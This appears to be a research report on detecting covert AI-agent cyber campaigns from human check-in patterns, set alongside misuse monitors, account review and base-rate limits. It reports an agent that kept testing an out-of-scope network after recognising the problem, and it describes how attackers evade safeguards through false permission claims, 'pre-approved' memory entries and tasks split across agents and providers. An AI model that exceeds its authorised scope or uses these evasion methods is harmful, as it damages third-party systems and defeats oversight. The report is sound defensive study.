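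Both authorised and unauthorised work can be done with or without human supervision. GTG-1002 was a covert campaign with human supervision, while Google's analysts believe that exploit_agent attacked without any. The participants in the penetration-testing experiment supervised work that was authorised, and the researchers' autonomous run was authorised but unsupervised.

Supervision was somewhat associated with staying inside the permitted scope. The autonomous run made 73 attempts to act outside it. Of the 20 supervised runs, 16 made fewer attempts than that, and the other four made between 85 and 133 each. With only one autonomous run for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much supervision usually helps.

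Permission depends on an agreement that may leave no trace in the agent's activity. *SudoBench* (2026) tests AI models with pairs of requests, one authorised and one unauthorised, which look identical to the model without information about the authorisation. With that information, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98% to 100% of the unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorised ones. The benchmark does not involve approval timing, but an analyst who has only a list of check-in times lacks similar context.

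Li acknowledged that the method had the same limit on Moltbook, where it could not distinguish malicious manipulation from harmless testing, legitimate collaboration or artistic performance. Li concluded that assessing intent required other methods.

At least one provider treats permission as something to establish separately. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing, reports that the provider's most restricted service blocks such testing until there are better ways to identify authorised users.

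### An experiment on agent logs

The closest experiment using agents' tool-call logs looked at attacks on agents rather than misuse by their users. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tried to detect sessions in which an outsider had altered what a tool received or returned. The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, files and databases.

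Some detectors received only metadata, such as which tools the agent called, in what order, and how long the responses were. Others received the content of the calls and responses. Zavrak measured performance by the probability that a detector would rank a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Detectors given only metadata scored about 0.64, while those given content scored above 0.89, with the best reaching 0.975.

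The metadata did not include times or approvals, so the low score is only indirect evidence about check-ins. The high scores may also be somewhat too high, because the attacks in the main dataset all targeted one model, while the normal sessions came from eight. A detector could have learned to recognise that model's style.

Zavrak did find and correct a different problem, the use of the same tasks in both the training and test data. This overlap raised the metadata score from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks. A detector trained on some of GTG-1002's approvals and tested on others could likewise score misleadingly well by learning the habits of one group. A fair test would use campaigns by operators who were not in the training data.

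## Does what people say and approve reveal more than when they do it?

What people say and approve usually reveals more than when they do it. Zavrak's detectors did much better with the content of tool calls than with metadata alone, and the same is probably true of check-ins, although nobody appears to have tested this. The action a person approves can show that an agent is about to enter someone else's system, but it rarely shows whether the system's owner agreed.

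### Ordinary reasons for a check-in

The table lists the most common reasons for stops and interruptions in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, as sorted by Claude.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
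| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

None of these reasons involves choosing an organisation to attack or deciding which stolen data to keep, so a check-in about either would stand out from ordinary coding. However, the published reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, so rarer reasons may be missing.

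Some of the categories would also fit an agent's check-ins with an attacker. An agent is requesting missing credentials whether it asks a programmer for a database password or an intruder for a stolen one. A reviewer would have to know whose database it was to tell the two cases apart.

### What different messages tell a reviewer

A bare "yes" shows only that someone, or a script, let the agent continue. In the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent stayed on its current line of attack after 83.9% of approvals and 55.3% of instructions that specified a next step. The agent's own proposal therefore contained most of the information about what happened next.

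A technical correction is better evidence that a person was reading the output and understood it. Only 40 of the 1,131 interventions in the experiment were corrections. In one session, a tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem and eventually gained full control of a machine on the internal network. An intruder would have the same reason to step in, so a correction suggests that the user is competent but not whether they are honest.

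Decisions about targets reveal more, because they name a system whose owner a reviewer can look up. They are also routine in permitted tests. When the agent reported newly discovered machines, the testers often chose which one to pursue.

Decisions about stolen data probably reveal the most. A tester usually needs only enough data to prove that a weakness exists, and Yu and colleagues gave testers no extra credit for exporting more data through access they had already demonstrated. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, chose which data to keep. Some authorised exercises do simulate data theft, but an instruction to keep the most valuable customer records or work out a ransom would be hard to explain as testing.

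### The same "yes" twice

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to test the shop's server. The agent finds an outdated component and asks whether to try a known attack on it. Eight seconds later the owner types "yes". The owner controls the server, so the approval is legitimate.

During the test, the agent finds a password that the shop uses to book deliveries with a courier. It reports that the password also seems to open the courier's customer database, and asks whether to log in and look around. The owner types "yes" again eight seconds later.

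Claude Code's default telemetry would record each reply as a three-character instruction sent eight seconds after the agent stopped. Logging the text would not distinguish them either, since both replies are "yes". A reader would need the agent's question before each reply and the tool call after it, which show that the second "yes" let the agent into another company's system.

That still does not establish misuse. The courier might have agreed to the test in an email the agent never saw, or the owner might have skimmed the question. The reviewer would have to find out who owned the database and what that owner had allowed.

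Something similar happened in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, when the tester picked an out-of-scope network from the agent's options. The agent later recognised that the network was not in the original scope, but kept testing it because the tester had chosen it. That one approval covered a series of actions that the tester never considered separately.

Sometimes even the approved action looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

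In one experiment, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's stated rules. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. With the original rules and a full history of the agent's actions, they approved 32.5%. With a display that linked the relevant earlier steps to their consequence, they approved 24.2%, although the difference between the two detailed displays was statistically uncertain. The scenarios were artificial, but the results suggest that honest people often approve harmful actions when the prompt shows only the next step. Approving a harmful action is therefore weak evidence that the person intended the harm.

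### False and genuine claims of permission

Users often tell an agent that they have permission, and so do attackers. GTG-1002's operators posed as employees of security firms, and less sophisticated attackers have succeeded with simpler stories. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes prompt logs that attackers left on computers where they had used AI models. Talos found that claiming to own the target was often enough to get a model to comply. Attackers also succeeded by describing their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses. One fraudster wrote into a model's persistent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so the claim carried over to every later session.

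Genuine testers make similar claims. In one workspace, Talos found an instruction file for a real, private bug bounty. It listed the permitted and excluded systems, the kind of testing allowed and the payment for each class of weakness. Talos concluded that the user appeared to be a legitimate researcher. A file like this is more useful than "I own this server" because a reviewer can compare it with the company's own rules. The reviewer needs to make that comparison because an attacker could also have written the file.

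Many honest testers would leave less evidence of authorization in the log. Their contract and scope document might be in an email or a company's files, and they might give the agent only the target's address. Logs of ordinary work often lack these documents, so their absence is weak evidence of misuse.

Talos found some cases hard to classify. One user's 64 sessions included work in a test environment and a report attributed to a security company, which suggested genuine consulting work. But the user also acknowledged that a server did not belong to the target, and the agent later tried passwords against it.

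The messages and actions in a log can contradict a user's claim of permission. Another user said they were stress-testing their own home network, but later messages referred to Android TVs, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. A third described the work as a competition while the agent tried to get into live surveillance-camera services. Approval times alone could not have exposed either story. But an attacker who keeps their story consistent will leave no such contradiction, so a plausible log does not prove permission.

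Models were inconsistent about checking whether the testing was authorized. In some sessions, the model asked for a link to the bug bounty or a written scope before it would start testing. In others, the user only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty.

### Evidence that could settle permission

Stronger evidence has to come from outside the conversation. A provider could ask a user to prove control over a target by adding a one-time code to the target's domain settings. Online services already use this method to check who runs a website. In the invented example, the shop's owner could have done this for the shop's domain but not for the courier's. The method is less convenient for consultants, who would need their client to add the code. An intruder who had already taken over the domain could also pass the check.

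For penetration tests, confirmation from the client would be more direct. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that the client sets the limits of a test. A provider could contact the client at an address it found independently and ask which systems the tester may attack, by what methods and on which dates. The answer would have to be specific, because permission to test a company's website does not cover its suppliers' systems.

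OpenAI and Anthropic both run verification programmes for security workers, which establish who is responsible for an account. OpenAI ties access through its programme to approved organisations, API keys and user IDs. However, verifying a user's identity does not show that a target's owner has agreed to the work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* therefore treats work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse, even if the user has passed the checks.

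Providers and customers could also record permission in a form that software can check. In some versions of *SudoBench*, the model receives a list of the resources the requester may read or change. The software also labels each document's source as verified or unverified, and the model must ignore any such label inside the document itself. That rule would stop a user from passing off a pasted claim of authorisation as verified. A similar system for penetration tests could store the scope the client confirmed and mark whether each approved action fell within it.

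Written limits alone are not enough. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, all the testers had the same written limits, but those with AI assistance made 505 attempts to act outside the scope, compared with eight by those without it. Four people accounted for most of the 505. The researchers recommend that software check each tool call against the list of authorised targets and block calls to any others. An approval for an out-of-scope system would then leave a clear record but have no effect.

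### Work split into harmless-looking tasks

Checking each approval against its target works less well when an attacker divides the work into separate requests. Requests to list the services on a server, check whether some passwords work and summarise a database could all be routine maintenance, but an operator might approve them in separate sessions as part of a single theft. GTG-1002's framework split its attacks in this way.

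*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) argues that a request carries almost no information in isolation. A prompt that triggers a safety filter could be a curious researcher's question, a typing error or the start of an attack, so the study assesses the user's whole session.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much the wider view helps. They used 583 benign tasks and 582 harmful ones, each of which earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen innocuous-looking requests. An AI model wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls. Other AI models monitored each conversation and scored how suspicious it was as it unfolded.

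The table gives results for one of the models tested as a monitor, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the harmful goal is completed.

| What the monitor saw | What it judged | Harmful conversations caught | Caught with a well-timed first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's current action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
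| Whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Whole conversation so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |

With access to the earlier messages, the monitor missed 6% of attacks, down from about 22%, even when it was still judging only the current action. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. A provider that acted on these early flags might interrupt someone who had not yet done anything wrong.

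The monitors also flagged harmful-sounding conversations in which nothing harmful happened. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most models. All the conversations were synthetic, so performance on real logs could differ.

Pramod and colleagues also retested monitors that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues had published in 2025. These monitors read the user's requests and the tools' output but not the agent's replies. Two of them caught 94% to 95% of the split tasks, so a monitor may not need the agent's replies to recognise the user's overall goal. But they did little better than guessing when the malicious instruction came from a tool instead of the user.

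Judging each conversation separately is not enough if the attacker opens a new one for each task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes that a provider keep a record of each user's past requests and the model's answers, and block the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse. This works only if the user keeps the same account.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a way to connect requests across accounts. They first built an attack in which a coordinating model divided a hacking exercise among other agents and described each part as ordinary engineering, without telling any of them the full goal. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack only about 20% of the time, though it caught nearly every attack that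 split the work within a single conversation.

Their own monitor first scores each request for suspicion, then groups it with requests of similar meaning from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, or a new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model checks whether the related requests together form an attack.

With ten times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, this monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of benign conversations. The standard monitor caught 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. With a hundred times as many benign conversations, this monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. Brown and colleagues found that this monitor's advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew, and real traffic would probably contain a much smaller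 share of attacks.

Neither the 2026 benchmark nor this experiment tested approvals, but the same methods could group approved actions by target or purpose. Grouping might show that approvals that each looked innocent together covered finding a company's servers, testing its passwords and copying its data. The experiment did not test whether a monitor could recognise permission. Brown and colleagues told their monitors to treat every hacking exercise as forbidden, so a tester with a signed contract who gave an agent the same tasks would have looked like an attacker.

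## What other signals do providers use, and what would check-in patterns add?

Providers already monitor conversations and their models' internal activity, review whole accounts and look for links between them. Human investigators handle the serious cases. Check-in patterns would probably add the most after investigators have found a campaign and want to know who decided what. They might also help reviewers choose which flagged accounts to read first.

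### From single requests to whole accounts

Pramod and colleagues describe two usual layers of defence. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers have many ways around it. A separate monitor therefore reads the traffic and can block it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several such monitors. Some read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response while another check examines it. OpenAI reserves this method for higher-risk uses. A fast classifier runs on all conversations. It passes material about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a slower reasoning model, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

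An account that crosses a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI looks for malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of a weakness). It may respond with extra monitoring, tighter restrictions or a ban. For accounts it considers higher risk, the model refuses more requests and the monitors read more context. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques.

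One account can also carry requests from thousands of people if a company has built a product on the API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the whole organisation can temporarily lose access over suspicious activity unless the company labels each user's requests with a separate identifier. A detector based on check-ins would need the same labels to tell one person's habits from another's.

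Measuring check-in patterns would also require putting requests in order. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for misalignment, which here means an agent acting outside its user's instructions. Some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI cannot link them into a complete record of what the agent did. The gaps between a person's approvals would be just as hard to recover from those requests.

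Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Penetration testing falls into "high-risk dual use", the category just below prohibited. Anthropic acknowledges that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Its classifiers cannot establish either, so Anthropic aimed to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to trusted users. It also blocks many lower-risk requests as a safety margin, accepting more false positives.

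Both companies therefore rely on verification to let legitimate testers through. Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access in October 2026. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a level for approved defenders.

Approval for Daybreak Blue covers a particular person or service but does not define which systems they may test. OpenAI advises customers to compare each sensitive tool call with the approved scope, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and keep audit logs. These human approvals happen in the customer's application, separately from OpenAI's API safeguards. The check-ins that could best show whether a tester stayed within the agreed limits may therefore never reach the misuse detection system.

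### Linking accounts and following leads

Attackers can open new accounts, so providers also look for links between accounts. In the distillation cases, Anthropic's evidence included shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. The content of requests can help too. Six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, and they reused versions of the same attack under different user IDs, which made the attacks easier to recognise. The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

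Some investigations start with information from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of a Cambodian scam network. A provider that sees only requests for translations or sales messages may not know that the recipients are being cheated, but a messaging company may receive complaints from them.

Neither company mentions the timing of human approvals in its account of its misuse safeguards. The companies may use it privately, since providers have reason not to publish every signal.

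### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's largest published study of cyber misuse, shows which features the company's investigators have found informative. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigations identified them. The sample includes only banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify what each one did.

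The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

ARiES adds these components. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who used Claude to build working malware receives a substantial score even if investigators know of no victim. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

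| Feature | Finding among the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | Correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score |
| Number of techniques | Correlation of 0.27 with the risk score |
| Product used | 80% misused Claude Code; risk did not differ significantly between products |
| Lateral movement | 54 accounts, with an average score of 56.4 against 46.8 overall |

Both correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, about 8% for skill and 7% for the number of techniques. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before calculating its correlation, because a component of a score tends to correlate with the total. Anthropic made a related point in September, saying that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

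Lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network, was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. This may partly reflect how the score works, since an attacker moving through a network has already broken in, which probably raises the impact component. The researchers made a correction for skill but report none for this.

Filtering for lateral movement would miss most of the accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher. In the first half of the study, 33.5% of accounts received such a rating, and in the second half 56.1% did, so the total was at least 279 of the 832 accounts. Only 54 accounts used lateral movement, so at least four in five of those rated medium risk or higher did not.

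Most users in the study asked Claude for help with preparation. They included 560 who used it to develop malware, about ten times as many as used it for lateral movement. Someone writing malware in a conversation doesn't have to approve the use of stolen credentials or movement through a network. The approvals that stood out in GTG-1002, just before each escalation, could therefore appear in only a minority of malicious accounts. That minority may be growing, since the researchers saw more requests for work inside networks in the second half of the year. Risk scores also rose, although better detection may explain part of that.

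### What a count of techniques misses

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but its list of techniques was unremarkable. Although it used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles and several low-risk accounts used more.

A list of techniques shows what kinds of action took place but not how they fitted together. For example, two attacks with the same 30 steps could both have a count of 30, even if one person asked Claude for help over a month and carried out each step by hand, while another gave an agent a target. The agent might work through all the steps in a day, using the result of each to choose the next.

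Guru and colleagues concluded that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. Its operators connected Claude Code to penetration-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to outside software. Claude could then run the tools and act on the results without someone copying commands back and forth. ATT&CK has no entries for this kind of autonomous work, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE, the organisation that maintains it.

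Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) to catch the techniques most associated with high scores. It is also developing signals for multistep autonomous execution, the AI's decisions to change direction during an attack, and operations that use tools through MCP. It has not explained how these signals will work or published any results.

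Check-in patterns could contribute to such a signal, because the two people in the example differ mainly in how much the agent does between human decisions. But a provider can already measure much of this from the agent's tool calls. For example, it can identify a long autonomous run from two hundred linked calls without a new instruction, even if no one records a missing check-in.

### No legitimate accounts to compare

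The study included only accounts that Anthropic had banned, so its correlations describe which banned accounts were more worrying but cannot show how to distinguish a malicious account from a legitimate one.

If 80% of comparable legitimate users use Claude Code, the same share as among the banned accounts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and using it is not evidence of misuse. Lateral movement appeared in 6.5% of the banned accounts. If it appeared in 0.1% of legitimate accounts, it would be 65 times as common among the banned ones. But authorised penetration testers also move through networks, and lateral movement might be at least as common among them as among the banned accounts. The study gives no figure for legitimate accounts or for penetration testers.

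The sample of 832 also excludes attackers who never triggered Anthropic's safeguards or drew an investigator's attention. A study of check-ins that used only banned accounts would have the same gaps.

### Campaigns that use several providers

Even a well-tested detector would have trouble recognizing an attack if each provider saw only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, and that attackers may use different AI models at different points. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that Anthropic benefited from seeing so much of GTG-1002's campaign, and that this advantage will shrink as attackers spread their work across providers.

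Splitting the work between models can also defeat their safeguards. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which dividing malicious programming tasks between Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate from 3%, when the models were used separately, to 43%. Some attackers run open models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them.

Check-ins would be split across models in the same way. Suppose an operator makes six decisions during a campaign, and the attack software sends the next task to Claude after three of them, to an OpenAI model after two, and to a model on the operator's own computer after one. Anthropic could see traces of three decisions and OpenAI of two. The gaps between check-ins would mislead both companies, because a long gap in one log might be a period when the operator was using another model.

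The report by Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposes several ways to combine such fragments. Agent identifiers would attach lasting, cryptographically verifiable credentials to an agent's traffic. When an agent contacted a critical infrastructure operator, such as a power company, the identifier would leave a record that investigators could match with records elsewhere. A shared alert standard would help AI companies report suspicious agents quickly and consistently. An Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would collect signals from model providers, cloud companies and others, and coordinate the response.

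Identifiers would be most useful for legitimate agents, because an attacker would have good reason not to carry one. An agent without one would look more suspicious only once most legitimate agents had them. The exchange could help more directly if two providers each reported a suspicious account and the times of its human instructions. An analyst could then check whether the same person seemed to be alternating between the accounts. All of this is still a proposal, and the report does not suggest sharing approval times.

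Mittelsteadt and colleagues list three separate questions for a detection system: whether activity is agentic, whether the agent is within its authorised limits and whether its behaviour is malicious. Check-in times mainly help answer the first.

### Where check-in patterns could help

Check-in patterns could at least help providers decide which cases to review first. Suppose a provider's other systems have flagged 200 accounts for possible hacking and its staff can read only 20 that day. If someone has just read an agent's findings and told it to continue into a new network, an intrusion may be under way, so a reviewer has good reason to open that account before one that was writing malware last week. The pattern would indicate urgency, but the reviewer would still need other evidence to determine whether the work was permitted.

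A ranking could also push serious cases down the list. Anthropic found that the espionage group GTG-10007 had agents collect public documents unattended, while its operators took part directly in intrusions. If long unattended runs always came first, reviewers might reach the document collection before the break-ins. Using check-ins to move cases up the queue, but never to close one, would be safer.

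Check-in patterns are most promising for reconstructing a known campaign, where investigators have other evidence that the activity was malicious and the check-ins only need to help explain it. They can show which decisions people kept for themselves, when the operators were at work, and perhaps whether one person was running several sessions. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 already includes details like this, such as the two to ten minutes operators spent on review before an attack. Approvals could also help establish responsibility, since a person who read a report on stolen credentials and then told the agent to use them would find it hard to blame the agent.

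That work depends on what the logs contain. If operators approved actions in their own software, investigators might have to recover the approval records from a seized or exposed server.

A change in an account's habits could be a sign that someone has stolen it. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let software use an account. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks. The keys belonged to real customers, so a provider could compare the new activity with each key's history.

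A small company's two programmers might give their agent instructions between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. and usually reply to its questions within a few minutes. If the account starts receiving instructions at 3 a.m. one week, and the agent works for hours between them, the provider could ask the company whether it recognises the activity. Replying takes a legitimate customer little effort, and the customer can answer a question that the provider can't settle from the log.

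The method would be weaker in the cases that Anthropic reported. The hacktivist's software rotated between stolen keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners'. API keys often belong to automated services, which may have no human check-ins to compare against. People's habits also change for ordinary reasons, such as a deadline, a new employee in another time zone or a switch to automatic approval.

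### Why overlapping evidence adds less

A signal can look useful when tested alone but add little to a system that already has similar evidence. Let $F$ be a flag from a content classifier and $C$ a suspicious check-in pattern. The combined likelihood ratio is:

$$LR(F, C) = LR(F) \times \frac{P(C \mid F, \text{misuse})}{P(C \mid F, \text{legitimate use})}$$

The last term compares only sessions that the classifier has already flagged. Suppose a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20 and, as in the hypothetical example at the start, the check-in pattern occurs in 30% of covert campaigns and 10% of legitimate sessions, a ratio of 3. If the two signals were independent within each group, their combined likelihood ratio would be 60.

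But the legitimate sessions that a hacking classifier flags are unusual. Many would be penetration tests, in which an agent works for a long time and a person returns at key decisions. If the pattern occurs in 25% of those flagged legitimate sessions and still in 30% of flagged campaigns, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.2. The combined ratio is then 24, and an analyst who multiplied 20 by 3 to get 60 would overstate the evidence by a factor of 2.5.

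A change in an account's check-in habits would have the same problem. A thief using a stolen key may also connect from a new internet address, send different kinds of requests and use far more computing power. If the provider has already noticed those changes, it learns little more from unusual check-in times.

Check-ins would add more when they revealed something the other signals missed, such as synchronised approvals across accounts that content and network data did not link.

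A provider could measure how much check-in patterns add by running its existing system on labelled cases with and without check-in features, then counting how many more misuse campaigns reviewers find with the same amount of work. Suitable labels would be hard to obtain, because the campaigns a provider already knows about probably include few that only check-ins could reveal.

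## How many innocent users would be flagged?

A detector based on check-ins would probably flag thousands of innocent sessions for every malicious one, because covert campaigns are presumably a rare use of agents and even a small error rate would affect many honest users.

### The base-rate problem

No provider appears to have published the base rate of covert campaigns, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose people run 1,000,000 long agent sessions in a month, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 9 malicious sessions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged session in 1,100 is malicious.

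The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of malicious sessions that the detector catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

$$P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

The table keeps the 9 true alarms and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
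|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.0009% (9 in a million) | 9 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 9 legitimate sessions in a million. Catching more attackers would hardly help, because finding all 10 malicious sessions would add one true alarm and leave the 10,000 false ones. The problem would remain even if the invented base rate were much too low. With 1,000 malicious sessions instead of 10, about 8% of the alarms would be right at a false-positive rate of 1%.

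Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it detects is. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produced 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only 66% of alarms were right. At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be right.

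Axelsson found that the detection rate mattered much less. If the detector caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the 66% would fall only to 58%. These numbers rested on assumptions about a small site in 2000, but the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

False alarms also affect the people who read them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but drew on studies of staff who monitor power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

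In the invented example, reading 10,000 flagged sessions for ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for ten people. A large provider could afford that. But each reviewer would find about one malicious session a month among a thousand innocent ones, and could easily start dismissing alarms out of habit.

### What five check-ins would add

The detector in that example is much better than one based on check-in times is likely to be. It is 90 times as likely to flag a malicious session as a legitimate one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of misuse by 90. In the earlier calculation, where attackers checked in half as often as honest users, five typical check-ins from an attacker multiplied those odds by only 4.6.

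With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a factor of 4.6 raises the probability of misuse to about 1 in 22,000. The session is more suspicious than average but still almost certainly innocent. Reaching even odds would take a factor of about 100,000, which would require roughly 38 check-ins.

That assumes all honest users check in at the same rate. If a fifth of them check in as rarely as attackers do, the factor cannot exceed 5, so no number of check-ins could raise the probability above 1 in 20,000.

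With five check-ins, a rule that sorted people by whether their gaps looked more like an attacker's or an honest user's misclassified about 27% of attackers and 18% of honest users. If all 1,000,000 sessions contained five check-ins, this rule would catch about 7 of the 10 malicious sessions and flag about 180,000 legitimate ones.

Check-ins would be more useful if other evidence had already narrowed the set of suspect sessions. Suppose a content classifier has selected a group of sessions, one in ten of which is malicious. A factor of 4.6 would raise the probability that a session is malicious from 10% to about 34%. But the legitimate sessions in that group would include many penetration tests with similar check-ins. If the factor were 1.2, as in the earlier example of overlapping signals, the probability would rise to only about 12%.

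### Who would bear the errors

False alarms would fall more heavily on some honest users than on others. If 5% of legitimate sessions have an unusual approval rhythm, the detector might wrongly flag 12% of them but only 0.4% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate would still be about 1%, but about 60% of the false alarms would come from that 5% of sessions.

False alarms would also add up for heavy users of agents. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of sessions at random, someone who ran 50 sessions a month would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm that month. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, because habits persist. A programmer whose agent runs every night could be wrongly flagged daily, while some users might never be flagged.

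Experienced developers would risk being flagged because they use auto-approve more often and leave fewer approvals in the log. Security testers would too, because many return to their agents at the same key decisions as an intruder would. People who run scheduled agents would also be at risk, since those agents may go weeks without a check-in.

A detector that used the time of day could flag night-shift workers, parents who work after their children are asleep, and people whose colleagues are in another time zone. Comparing each user's activity with that user's past activity would help people with steady habits, but not people whose shifts change every week.

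Some disabled people's approval patterns might also look unusual. A person who uses a screen reader or dictates instructions may take longer to answer an approval prompt. Someone who finds typing painful may write one long instruction and turn on auto-approve to avoid dozens of small decisions. Someone with a chronic illness may stop work for hours without warning. No published study appears to have measured how disabilities affect the way people check in on agents, so a provider would not know how many of these users it was flagging unless it tested for this.

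A human rhythm of work might instead help to clear users of suspicion. *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, argues that even a heavy individual user needs to read, think and sleep, and returns to the same projects over time. It calls for enforcement to distinguish such people from businesses that share or resell accounts. Checking for this rhythm is a reasonable test for account sharing, because one person can't work around the clock on dozens of subjects. But it would be a poor test for espionage, because GTG-1002's operators also read the agent's findings and returned to the same targets over several days. The test could also count against an honest user who ran many agents in parallel.

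### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish comparable counts.

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and the January 2026 edition of its report gave 1.45 million for the second half. The total for early 2026 was nearly eight times higher than that, and Anthropic does not explain the increase.

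In the first half of 2026, the company overturned 10.6% of the bans that users appealed. The rate seems to have been lower in the second half of 2025, at about 3%. No AI Lockout, a campaign site that cites Anthropic's report, lists 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for that period.

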